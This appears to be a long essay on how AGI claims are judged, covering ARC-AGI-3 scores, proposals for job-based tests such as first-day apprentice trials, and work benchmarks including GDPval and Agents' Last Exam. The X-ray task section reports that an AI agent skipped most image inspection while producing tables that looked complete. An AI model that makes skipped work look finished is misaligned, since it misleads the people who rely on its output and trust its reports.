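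Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, made the same point about the name in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the result impressive but not proof of AGI "despite the name of the task", and he expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. But he also took Astra's shorthand as a vindication, because he had argued for almost a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world.

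A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed since 1950, including several based on school or employment. It found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and noted that nobody had evaluated Astra on some of the abilities these proposals cover. The society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI had announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only formalized and checked it.

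Broader measures showed less progress than ARC-AGI-3. On the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, Astra scored 61, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If a single general ability determined scores on both tests, a 55-point rise on ARC-AGI-3 should have come with at least some rise on the index. This is only weak evidence against a single ability, because Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a harder version the next day, and the old one may have been too easy to show the improvement.

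### How much the name contributed

The name affected the discussion. Both ARC Prize and Marcus had to explain that a nearly perfect score on a test with "AGI" in its name was not proof of AGI. In its announcement, OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but few readers would take that score to mean AGI had arrived.

But the executives probably didn't need the score, or the test's name, to make their claims. Huang first announced AGI in March, the same month that the leading models scored 0.5% or less on the new test. Brockman spoke of most people's thresholds for AGI instead of any particular benchmark. Both also had commercial reasons to use the term. Brockman's remarks don't support The Next Web's claim that OpenAI declared the AGI era "on the strength of a 99.9% score".

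One case can't separate the effect of the name from the effects of a much better model and a large publicity campaign. To isolate the name's effect, researchers could show the same result to two groups of readers, call the test "ARC-AGI-3" for one and "ARC-Games" for the other, and ask each group how close AI is to AGI. This case is also a poor guide to how often names mislead people, since it attracted attention because people disagreed about the claim.

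### Scores by December 2026

Other companies soon caught up. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives most of the later scores by harness:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that doesn't name the harness. The model scored 81.2% in the standard harness, so the higher score must come from a different one, probably the adapter. The same list gives 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, probably also with the adapter.

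With the adapter, the leading models now score so close to the maximum that the test hardly separates them. In the standard harness, the scores of the three newest models in the table still span 31 points, and Fable 5.2 leads instead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Two competing companies can therefore both truthfully claim first place on ARC-AGI-3 by citing different harnesses.

ARC Prize's annual competition required programs to run without internet access on limited hardware, and it let contestants build their own harnesses. Faisal reports that a team from Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It ran an open-source model on one graphics card for nine hours and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary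 choices in design and training. These entries show that systems running on limited hardware can do well on the games, but their scores shouldn't be ranked with those of the commercial models, because contestants built these systems for this competition.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test for an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. Many people might fail such a test. In that case a low score, like one on Humanity's Last Exam, wouldn't show that a machine lacks the breadth of ability most people have.

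## The apprentice's first day and other proposals to judge AGI claims by work

Most adults hold a job at some point, and nearly all of them get through the first day. Several people have proposed that an AI system should have to do something similar before anyone calls it AGI. Their proposals differ in how good the work must be and whether the system must learn the job during the test.

### Nilsson's employment test

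In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Nilsson thought that programs should be able to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*). He proposed measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably, which gives a percentage instead of a pass or fail.

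In his lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. They include paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, marriage counselor and geographer.

The fraction depends on how jobs are counted. Suppose an economy has ten kinds of job, and 60% of its workers do the same one. A system that can do only that job scores 10% by kinds of job and 60% by number of workers. Nilsson's wording suggests the first count. OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI by "economically valuable work", suggests weighting jobs by what they are worth.

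Nilsson later changed the test to require only the capability to automate a job, whether or not employers had replaced anyone, according to *What is AGI?* (2013) from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. One of his reasons was that many jobs would disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips had. MIRI suggested testing this capability with a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's license. For machines, such exams could have the same weakness as the bar exam, because a system might pass without being able to do the work.

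Nilsson also cared about how a system came to do its jobs. Instead of a special-purpose system for each job, he wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopts this goal and illustrates the difference with IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Engineers would have had to reprogram much of Watson to move it to insurance or call-center work. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person who faces a new sort of task.

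The employment test doesn't check for this quality. Clerk, the hypothetical system whose developer trained it separately for each job, would score well on the fraction of jobs it can do, even though it is the kind of system Nilsson didn't want.

### Holding down a job

In *Beyond the Turing Test* (Newman, 2023), the main question about AI is whether it can "hold down a job". Newman defines human-level performance on a task as the level at which employers would stop paying people to do it. This is harder to fake than a demonstration, but he acknowledges that counting lost jobs has problems. Employers may be slow to change or to trust a machine, the law may require a licensed person, and the evidence arrives long after the system has become good enough. A cheap, fast machine might also replace people before it can do the work as well as they do. Employment figures can therefore make AI look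 either less or more capable than it is.

Newman prefers trial projects, which some companies already use in hiring. An AI system would get a piece of work that takes a skilled person hours or days and depends on background knowledge an employee picks up over time. He doesn't see how to design such a project for jobs with a lot of contact with customers or colleagues.

### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test, in which a judge designs several days of work that the test subject does through a computer. The subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, has internet access, a web browser and Zoom, and does not know in advance what the job will be. In Ng's example, the subject is trained as a call-center operator, then takes calls and gets feedback along the way. The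 AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

Ng keeps the job secret because developers tend to tune their models, at least indirectly, to published test questions. He also thinks any fixed set of questions covers only a small part of intelligence, whereas a judge can choose any kind of work. Turing's judges had the same freedom, but Ng's test doesn't reward deception. He notes that in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the Turing test, programs needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges.

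The proposal leaves the human standard unclear. The bar is moderate if the machine is compared with a lawyer who has just had the same day of call-center training. It is much higher if the person has answered calls for ten years, and the machine's training period then matters less. Ng also doesn't specify how many jobs a system must pass. Clerk could pass once if the judge happened to choose a job Clerk already knew.

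Ng writes that it would be good if every current system failed, because this would reduce hype. A judge who agreed could easily design a job that hardly any person could do, so the test needs human subjects to show that the work is reasonable.

### The first-day standard

The first-day standard seems to have no single author. A newcomer with normal instruction sets the bar, in place of Ng's skilled professional.

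The coffee test, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues proposed in 2012, is a smaller version of the same idea. A robot has to enter an ordinary American house, find the coffee and the machine, work out what the buttons do and make a cup. The test came from a 2007 prediction by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak that nobody would ever build such a robot. Foresight Institute points out that the job of housekeeping cleaner, which is on Nilsson's list, already includes this task.

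*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) presents Trainee-Bench, the nearest published version of a full first day. In this simulated workplace, an AI agent plays a corporate intern whose tasks include auditing transactions, attending meetings and planning an advertising campaign. The researchers wrote 181 task templates, and software fills in new names, files and figures each time, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing answers. Each scenario combines two to six tasks with different deadlines. A meeting may interrupt other work, and the agent may learn about its next assignment only by attending.

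The instructions deliberately leave out information the agent needs, such as a password, a manual or something only a colleague knows. The agent has to find it by searching the files or asking simulated colleagues. Checkpoints give credit for partial progress and produce written feedback on what the agent missed.

However, Trainee-Bench covers only office work and mainly compares AI models with each other. To apply the first-day standard, researchers would also have to have human newcomers do the same day's work.

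### A day at a support desk

The first-day standard has no agreed written procedure, but a test could start with a company that sells booking software to hair salons and needs someone to answer customers' emails.

A supervisor explains the product for half an hour, hands over a six-page guide and answers four emails while the newcomer watches. The newcomer then answers 24 more, with the supervisor available by chat. The guide covers most of these emails, but one customer wants an $80 refund, and the guide doesn't mention that refunds above $50 need the supervisor's approval. A sensible newcomer asks the supervisor before promising the money.

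After the eighth email, the supervisor corrects the apprentice, explaining that the company never promises a date for a repair. Four of the remaining 16 emails come from customers who want that promise. In the afternoon the company changes its cancellation rule, and several later emails depend on the new rule.

Twenty people with no experience of support work each do this job separately for a day. The AI system also does it 20 times, with different names and details and no memory of its earlier attempts. Two judges who have trained support staff elsewhere then read all 40 sets of emails and chats without knowing which came from people. For each set, they say whether they would want this newcomer back tomorrow. If they say yes to 17 of the 20 people, the system needs at least 17 yeses to pass. Repeating the day reduces the influence of luck. One reader had objected to a bet Marcus made on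 AI's abilities on the grounds that a system could always succeed once by a fluke.

### A day with a plumber

Suppose an apprentice joins a plumber who is replacing the pipes under a kitchen sink. The plumber shows the apprentice where to shut off the water and says not to turn it back on without permission. The plumber then cuts a length of copper pipe, scrapes the rough edge from the inside and connects the pipe with a fitting.

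The apprentice has to clear the cupboard, fetch the right fittings from the van, cut ten lengths of pipe to written measurements and assemble two simple joints. After the third length, the plumber points out that its edge is still rough. The remaining seven show whether the apprentice learned from the correction. One written measurement is wrong and would leave a gap, and an old valve is stuck. The apprentice should report both problems instead of forcing the valve or cutting a useless piece of pipe.

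A second plumber can inspect the pipes and test the joints for leaks without knowing who made them. The plumber in the kitchen will notice a robot, so that plumber's judgment can't be blind. As at the support desk, 20 beginners do the same work, and the judges decide whether they would want each one back.

A qualified plumber would have to plan the pipework, find the cause of a leak and work alone, but these tasks don't belong in this test because no apprentice does them on the first day.

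### How many jobs would make a system general?

Passing in these two jobs would not show much generality. Suppose someone had drawn them at random from a list of all jobs that accept beginners. A system that could pass in only 22% of those jobs would still have about a 5% chance of passing in both. The table applies the same reasoning to larger samples, and gives the lowest share that is still reasonably compatible with each result:

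| Jobs passed | Share of all beginners' jobs the system can probably pass |
|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | At least 22% |
| 8 of 10 | At least 49% |
| 10 of 10 | At least 74% |
| 21 of 22 | At least 80% |
| 29 of 29 | At least 90% |

AGI Society describes a precedent for requiring eight successes out of ten. Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and considered eight successes strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. If the tasks had been a random sample, eight successes would suggest only that the system could do about half of all such tasks. Marcus and Brundage chose theirs deliberately, so the calculation applies only loosely.

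The required share of passes should depend on what people can do. A typical person wouldn't pass in every job, since some people faint at the sight of blood and others can't stay polite to angry customers. Suppose a typical person would pass in 80% of beginners' jobs. Requiring at least 21 passes out of 22 would show that a system reaches that level, but it would also fail about 95% of the people who are exactly at that level.

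A fairer rule would have people try the same 22 jobs and require the system to match their typical total, which would be 17 or 18. This would still exclude narrow systems, since one that could pass in half of all beginners' jobs would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 17. About twenty jobs would therefore be a reasonable minimum, as long as the developer doesn't know in advance which ones. The organizers should also draw jobs from separate groups, such as office work, care, sales and construction, so that similar jobs don't dominate the sample.

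Work has an advantage over puzzles as a test of AGI, because there are lists of jobs, however imperfect, while nobody can list every skill a human can acquire.

### Learning during the test

A judge who sees only 24 excellent support emails can't tell whether the system learned the job that morning or had practiced on a million similar emails. On the apprentice's first day, the emails written after the supervisor's correction are more revealing. The supervisor has just explained a rule specific to this company, so the newcomer has to learn it and apply it to customers who word the same request differently.

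The first-day standard is closer than other work tests to ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which depends on how efficiently a system learns. Everyone gets the same half hour of explanation, guide and examples, so the procedure controls how much experience they have of the job, though not what they knew before. An AI model may have read thousands of plumbing manuals, and a person has spent years handling objects and dealing with other people. The local rules matter most because neither could have learned them in advance.

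The first day also tests learning from other people, which ARC-AGI-3 leaves out because its games have no teacher. At work, someone explains things, and a newcomer has to decide when to interrupt them. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, a later essay by Newman based on discussions with AI researchers and others, gives the example of a support specialist, who must learn about new features and faults as they appear. The specialist must also know when to ask for help, whom to ask and what to ask for without wasting the helper's time. Participants in those discussions broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the last barriers to AI exceeding human abilities.

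Fu and colleagues tried to measure learning from feedback by adding a second day to Trainee-Bench, with the same kinds of tasks in the same order but different details. After the first day, the agent received comments on what it had missed and wrote itself advice. The checkpoint score then fell from 0.42 to 0.36 for an agent built on GPT-4o, and from 0.36 to 0.33 for one built on DeepSeek-R1. The researchers found that the advice often concerned a mistake that didn't come up again, while the agent failed at some other point.

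Both models are old, so these scores don't show what AI can do now. The setup is more useful than the scores because it tests skill and learning separately. A system that does well on its first day but doesn't improve with feedback is skilled but has not shown that it learns on the job.

Another experiment shows why the judges should record how much help a newcomer gets. On a group of hard tasks, GPT-4o scored 0.24 alone and 0.83 when people gave it hints about how to approach the tasks. If a supervisor gives enough hints, the result mostly measures the supervisor's ability. Human newcomers need help too, so a fair test compares how much help people and machines need to reach the same result.

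Critics of Ng's test question whether any such job can require new learning. A contributor to the forum thread *The Batch* argues that judges have to build a test from familiar tools and procedures, which AI models have already seen in training. A model might then pass by recombining known patterns without learning as a person does.

A machine might succeed by recombining old knowledge, which is a good reason to include rules that the organizers have just invented. But human newcomers also rely on familiar patterns. A waiter who changes restaurants already knows how to take an order and has to learn only the menu, the table numbers and the chef's temperament. A standard that disqualified a machine for recombining old knowledge would also disqualify the waiter.

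### Would most people pass?

The harder proposals set tests that people would fail too. MIRI doubts that any single human could pass the vocational exams for a long list of important jobs. Newman mentions an even more demanding test from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, which requires an AI system to turn $100,000 into $1 million in profit. Most adults would fail it, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

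Nilsson expected colleagues to call his test too difficult. He answered that "humans do all of those things", so he couldn't see what else human-level AI could mean. No individual does all those jobs, so his claim is true only of humans collectively. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of its puzzles has the same ambiguity.

MIRI's better answer is that many unusually skilled people could perhaps pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep should be able to train much faster. This makes the employment test fairer, but only by judging the system on what it can learn instead of what it can already do. The first-day standard also judges what the system can learn, but it doesn't require imagining a lifetime of training for each exam.

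A skilled-worker bar also tests generality and level of intelligence together. Musser treats the two as independent, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Newman notes that the people who usually do a job tend to be better at it than average, because they chose work that suits them and have practiced it. A machine that falls short of them may lack breadth, or it may be mediocre at every job, as many people would be. A newcomer's bar requires less skill, so the result depends more on breadth.

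### What a specialist could pass

AI researchers have often mistaken success at one hard task for general intelligence. In 1958 Newell and colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, although they allowed that some trick might work as differently from a human mind as a wheel does from a leg. MIRI adds that a researcher in the 1960s might have said the same about a self-driving car. Google built one partly by first mapping nearly every road and parking lot in the country in great detail, which helps with little besides driving.

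Even impressive work in a single job is therefore weak evidence. Testing many randomly chosen jobs mostly solves this problem, but a rich company could still build a separate system for each of 1,500 jobs and sell them under one name. Random sampling would not expose this, because the collection would cover every job on the list. The organizers could include newly invented jobs, for which no specialist exists. They should also forbid the developer from reprogramming anything between jobs, the rule that Adams and colleagues place first among their requirements for AGI.

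If the collection still passed, it would be hard to deny that the combined system was general. A test of work can't settle whether the system has one mechanism inside or 1,500, though that matters to people who define intelligence by its inner workings.

### Bodies, licenses and trust

An AI system might fail the plumbing test because it lacks good hands. WHYY's *Why trade jobs like plumbing are safe from A.I.* quotes an expert named Krishnaswamy on why impressive films of robots can mislead. When the humanoid robot Atlas crosses scaffolding, its operators know the surroundings and have carefully planned its actions. Most autonomous robots at real job sites work in predictable places such as warehouses, while a plumber may work in a cramped row house one day and somewhere very different the next.

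The organizers could separate a system's intelligence from its equipment by having 20 human beginners do the plumbing test through the same robot the AI system uses. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* points out that people already operate machines and even perform surgery remotely. It estimates that a person at the controls of most machines becomes passable within hours and proficient within months. If the plumber would want 15 of the beginners back but rejects the AI system almost every time, the robot's hands are not the main problem. If the beginners fail too, the organizers can't conclude anything about the AI system's intelligence from the result.

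Being unable to do manual work doesn't make a paralyzed person less intelligent, and Hendrycks and colleagues also leave physical skill out of their definition of AGI. But a company that tests its system only on desk jobs should claim generality only for desk jobs. Anyone who says that a system can do most human work has to include plumbing, because the customer needs the pipe fixed, whichever part of the machine falls short.

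Licensing and trust are smaller problems for an apprenticeship test. An apprentice usually works under someone else's license, and an AI system could do the same during a trial. Employers' reluctance to hire a machine doesn't affect the result, because the employers in the trial have agreed to take part. Nilsson's revised test has the same advantage, since it measures what machines could do if people let them.

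### What a modest pass is worth

Employers expect little from someone on the first day. According to Kellogg Insight (2026), the economists Rayo and Garicano argue that AI tools can complete many of an apprentice's basic tasks almost entirely on their own, which makes apprentices less valuable to the people who teach them. If the first day consists mainly of these tasks, a system could pass a first-day test without any of the qualities that make an apprentice worth training.

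An employer accepts poor work on the first day because it expects better work later. This is usually reasonable with people, since someone who follows instructions and remembers corrections will probably be useful in a few months. A machine might do just as well on the first day and never improve. Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, similarly argues that people designed tests on the assumption that everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence.

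The best remedy is to extend the test beyond the first day. On the fifth day, the supervisor could check whether the newcomer remembers what they were told on the first. After a month, the employer would know whether the system still needs the same corrections. Longer trials cost more, so it would make sense to use the first day as a screening test and continue only with the systems that pass.

Failure on the first day is more informative than success, if the system had suitable equipment and human newcomers managed the same work. A system that can't do a beginner's work after normal instruction doesn't yet have the breadth of a typical adult, even if it can prove theorems that no adult beginner could follow.

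### The cost of live judging

Realistic tests of work are expensive even when everyone gets the same tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) estimates that GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, required hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars.

A rough estimate of the first-day test's cost assumes that supervision costs $400 a day and each human beginner is paid $150. With 22 jobs and 20 beginners in each, the human results would cost about $242,000. Supervising one AI system for the same number of days would cost $176,000, before paying for computing, robots and judges. This is more than nine times the cost of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run on ARC-AGI-3. A large AI company could easily afford the test before announcing AGI, but it would be too expensive to repeat for every small update.

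The test can't be repeated exactly, because supervisors' moods and customers vary. Driving tests have the same problem, because no two learners meet the same traffic. Examiners deal with it by using a common marking sheet, and several judges could do the same here. If they often disagreed about the same day's work, nobody should rely on their decisions. Fu and colleagues' method of filling templates with new details would also help, because it keeps the difficulty roughly constant without letting developers train on the answers.

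Fixed benchmarks remain better for measuring small improvements from one model to the next, while live trials better suit a claim that a company makes rarely and that would matter a great deal if true.

### Does a learning test have to answer to work?

ARC Prize could reply that all this is irrelevant to its benchmark, because the foundation doesn't regard skill acquired from training data as intelligence. If a test is meant only to measure how quickly systems learn unfamiliar games, a system's poor performance at a support desk doesn't show that the test is inaccurate. An eye test can likewise be accurate without predicting who will become a good pilot.

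This defense works as long as the claim stays narrow. If a high score is taken as evidence of general intelligence, the system should also be able to learn things other than games, such as ordinary jobs. The objection that skill may reflect extensive training rather than intelligence applies strongly to Nilsson's test. It applies less strongly to the first-day standard, which tests what a newcomer learns during the day. Someone who defines intelligence as the ability to learn could therefore reject expert output as a criterion and still accept the first-day standard.

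Hendrycks and colleagues raise a different objection, that a system may solve broad tasks through "compensatory strategies". For example, a system that can't form lasting memories might keep an enormous file of notes and search it before every reply. This would satisfy the supervisor, but a memory test would reveal the weakness. Work tests are therefore poor at showing which abilities a system lacks, and researchers who want to know that should use cognitive tests too. But if the notes work reliably for months and across many jobs, it is less clear that the missing ability matters to the AGI claim.

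Other critics doubt that human work is the right comparison for AI. Davis observes that a new technology often changes the whole process instead of taking over a person's part in it, so measuring AI against human abilities may not help predict how useful it will be. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a research center at the University of Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* that objects to asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human. Brynjolfsson (2022) warns of a "Turing Trap", in which machines replace workers instead of helping them, wealth and power become concentrated, and people without power can't improve their situation.

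These are good reasons not to make replacing workers the goal of AI research, but they don't show that work is a bad test of whether someone has already built AGI. A company that sells a useful tool doesn't need to compare it with an apprentice unless it announces that the tool has the breadth of human ability, because the company is then already comparing it with people.

### Which claims the standard fits

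The fair test depends on what the speaker has claimed:

| Claim about an AI system | Fair test of work |
|---|---|
| It outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Skilled work in a large sample of jobs; a first day is too easy |
| It can do most human professions as well as a typical person | The level of an ordinary worker in each profession |
| It can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently | First days in about twenty jobs, then later days to check for improvement |
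| It has the versatility of a well-educated adult | First days in desk jobs, as a supplement to cognitive tests |
| It learns unfamiliar games efficiently | None |

In the third row, a pass would support the claim but not prove it, because jobs are a small part of what people can learn. Repeated failure would count heavily against it. In the first row, it doesn't matter how the system acquired its skill, so Clerk would deserve to pass.

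An announcement that AGI has arrived is hardest to judge when it doesn't define the term. Ng believes the public takes AGI to mean computers that are as intelligent as people and can do most or all knowledge work. He cites no survey, so this may be only his impression. But if he is right, someone who uses the term without explanation should expect listeners to take it as a claim about jobs, and can't fairly object when they ask to see the system do one. A speaker who means something else can avoid the test by saying so.

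## How AI systems do on simulated jobs

Live trials are expensive, so researchers usually test AI systems on copies of work that a professional has already done. They give a system the original instructions and files, then compare its result with the professional's. The best-known benchmarks of this kind don't have "AGI" in their names, but they are closer than puzzles to the work that OpenAI's Charter describes.

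### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. The occupations were chosen because they pay large amounts in total wages and consist mostly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The main results come from 220 of these tasks, which OpenAI has made public.

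The AI system gets the request and the files and has one chance to produce the finished product. Another professional from the same occupation compares its work with the human expert's, without being told which is which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess the source anyway, partly because xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Two graders agreed 71% of the time.

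In the first results, from October 2025, graders rated 47.6% of the products from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as the expert's or better. If ties are rare, a score of 50% means that the system and the experts are about equal, so 47.6% is a much better result here than it would be on an exam. A reader who knew only the benchmark's name might wrongly think that AI could do 47.6% of the work in the economy.

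When OpenAI's GPT-5 lost a comparison, other experts who reviewed its work most often judged it usable but weaker. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ratings, roughly 3%, were for work that would do real harm, such as a wrong diagnosis.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the model first. If the model takes time *M*, checking its work takes *R*, doing the job by hand takes *H*, and the model's work is good enough with probability *w*, the expected time is

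*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

The average task took a professional 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to check. GPT-5 needed between four and five minutes, and its win rate was 39%. If the professional checks GPT-5's work and redoes the task whenever it loses, the expected total is about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it this way made the professional only 1.12 times as fast. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the professional would have been quicker working alone. This calculation undervalues the models because it discards every losing product, including the usable ones. But it also leaves out the harm from any catastrophic mistake that the professional fails to notice.

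The human completion times are also uncertain because the experts reported their own. OpenAI's GDPval paper gives a median of five hours for the 220 public tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which adds 83 tasks from 36 other occupations, puts the GDPval median at 2.34 hours.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, collected mostly by paying freelancers for samples of their past work. The researchers belong mainly to the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, both of which also worked on Humanity's Last Exam. The projects include animation, architecture, game development and data analysis, and the median one took a person 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and input files and has to deliver the whole project.

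Three trained evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers had considered a detailed checklist for each project, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. At the freelancers' prices, it would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. For example, one video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did better at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

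The paper reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. Nearly all the work failed, however, and two people who each rejected 97% of the deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the evaluators could recognize good work, though there is no reason to doubt that most of this work was bad.

GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of the freelance projects, compared with its 39% win rate on GDPval. In the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues gave it an AGI Score of just under 60%. These results are compatible, because the freelance projects are longer and include more video and three-dimensional design, and GDPval's win rates were also lower on longer tasks. But someone could have made GPT-5 look close to human ability, or far from it, by choosing which score to cite. All three scores are more than a year old, so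 none describes the best systems of late 2026.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI system able to automate all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of people's general cognitive skills. The condition matters because Clerk, the hypothetical system trained separately for each job, might automate the work without having those skills. They also say that even a perfect score on the index wouldn't show that AI matches people at all remote work, because the index leaves out teamwork and projects that require contact with the client.

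### Agents' Last Exam

The two benchmarks above depend on human graders, which makes them slow and expensive to run. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) grades mostly with software. The benchmark, led from the University of California, Berkeley, had 1,490 tasks by June 2026, of which 323 still awaited a final quality check. More than 250 experts from 55 fields contributed projects that had typically taken them days or weeks. The fields cover only work done on a computer. An agent gets a description, the input files and a virtual computer with the right professional software, and has up to five hours to save its results in a folder.

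The grading program usually applies a strict test before it gives any partial credit. In one task, the agent writes instructions for a machine that cuts metal parts. If the cutting tool would crash into something, the score is zero. Otherwise the program compares the simulated part with the correct one and calculates

score = 0.70 × (share of the surface within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share within 2 mm)

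An agent that gets 80% of the surface within 0.3 mm, and all of it within 2 mm, scores 0.86. This would raise its average score but wouldn't count as a full pass, which requires full credit.

The best system in the June paper, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex harness, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks. In the easiest group it fully passed 38.1% and averaged a score of 64.7%. In the hardest group it passed none and averaged 11.2%. Its work is compared with the expert's own finished project, which serves as the answer key. No second expert attempted the same task under the same rules, so the scores don't measure how often a competent professional would pass.

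### Nine chest X-rays

One task in Agents' Last Exam uses nine chest X-rays. Two people have drawn a box on each image around what they believe is atelectasis, a partly collapsed area of lung. Their boxes differ, and the agent has to decide whose is better.

The agent receives the images, both sets of boxes, the readers' notes and exact rules for the answers. It is supposed to inspect every image in a medical viewing program and then fill in three tables: the chosen boxes, a log of the decisions and a final impression of each case.

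The grading program first checks that the tables exist and have the right format. The log and the impressions must then match a hidden answer key exactly. For the boxes, the agent must choose the right reader, and the area its box shares with the correct box must be at least half of the total area the two cover. Two boxes of the same size just meet this limit if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

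Claude Opus 4.7 filled in all three tables for all nine cases and scored 0.33. The record of its work shows that it looked closely at only a few of the images. For the rest, it relied on the boxes' coordinates and rules of thumb, so its tables looked complete even though it had skipped much of the work.

This task is harder than a first day at work in one way, because a newcomer without medical training would fail it too. A fairer comparison is a trained reader's first day at a new hospital. That reader would face several difficulties, and have some advantages, that the agent didn't:

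- **A colleague to ask.** A reader who was unsure about the fourth image could show it to someone else. The agent had nobody to ask.
- **Unclear instructions.** A busy doctor might only say "sort out the cases where these two disagree". The agent's brief specified every column and every permitted answer.
- **Interruptions.** An urgent scan might arrive after the third case, and the reader would have to return to the others later.
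- **Correction.** A supervisor who checked the first few decisions could tell the reader to open every image. The agent got no feedback before it finished.

The lack of correction from a supervisor matters most in this case, since the agent's mistake was easy to explain and perhaps easy to fix. After being corrected, one system might follow the advice for the rest of the day, while another might go back to guessing after two images. Both would get the same score on this test, but only the first would be worth keeping in the job. Sun and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the failures they studied in this model came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Asking a colleague a question would often prevent such mistakes.

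### Adding colleagues, faults and experience

Other benchmarks restore some of these conditions. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) simulates a software company in which language models play the agent's coworkers. The agent can ask them for help, although they may be more patient than real coworkers. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) connects its assignments so that an agent can apply experience from earlier ones to later ones. Connecting assignments in the X-ray task would show whether the agent handled a second set of images better than the first.

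*OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope when something goes wrong. It has 100 work scenarios from 65 specialized fields. A language model simulates the workplace software, so when the agent looks up a record, that model generates the reply. This lets the researchers test jobs for which no public copy of the software exists. They also introduce faults on purpose. Some produce an error message, while others degrade the data without any error message. The second kind is more like the wrong measurement in the plumbing test, because the agent has to notice the problem by itself.

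This method's weakness is that the model simulating the workplace can also make mistakes. Hu and colleagues found that a model that does well as an agent isn't necessarily good at simulating the environment, so an agent's score may depend partly on which model simulates the workplace. The score also depends on the agent's settings. GPT-5.2 scored 27.5 points higher at the highest reasoning effort than at the lowest.

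In a separate GDPval experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues made the instructions less clear by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and had trouble working out the missing context. A person might also have done worse, but at work they could have asked for the missing details.

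### GPT-6 Astra on games and on work

The dispute over ARC-AGI's name calls for a comparison between scores on its games and scores on work, preferably for the same model. OpenAI reported both when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The table also includes an earlier OpenAI model and one from Anthropic:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 30.2% | 7.8% |
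| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
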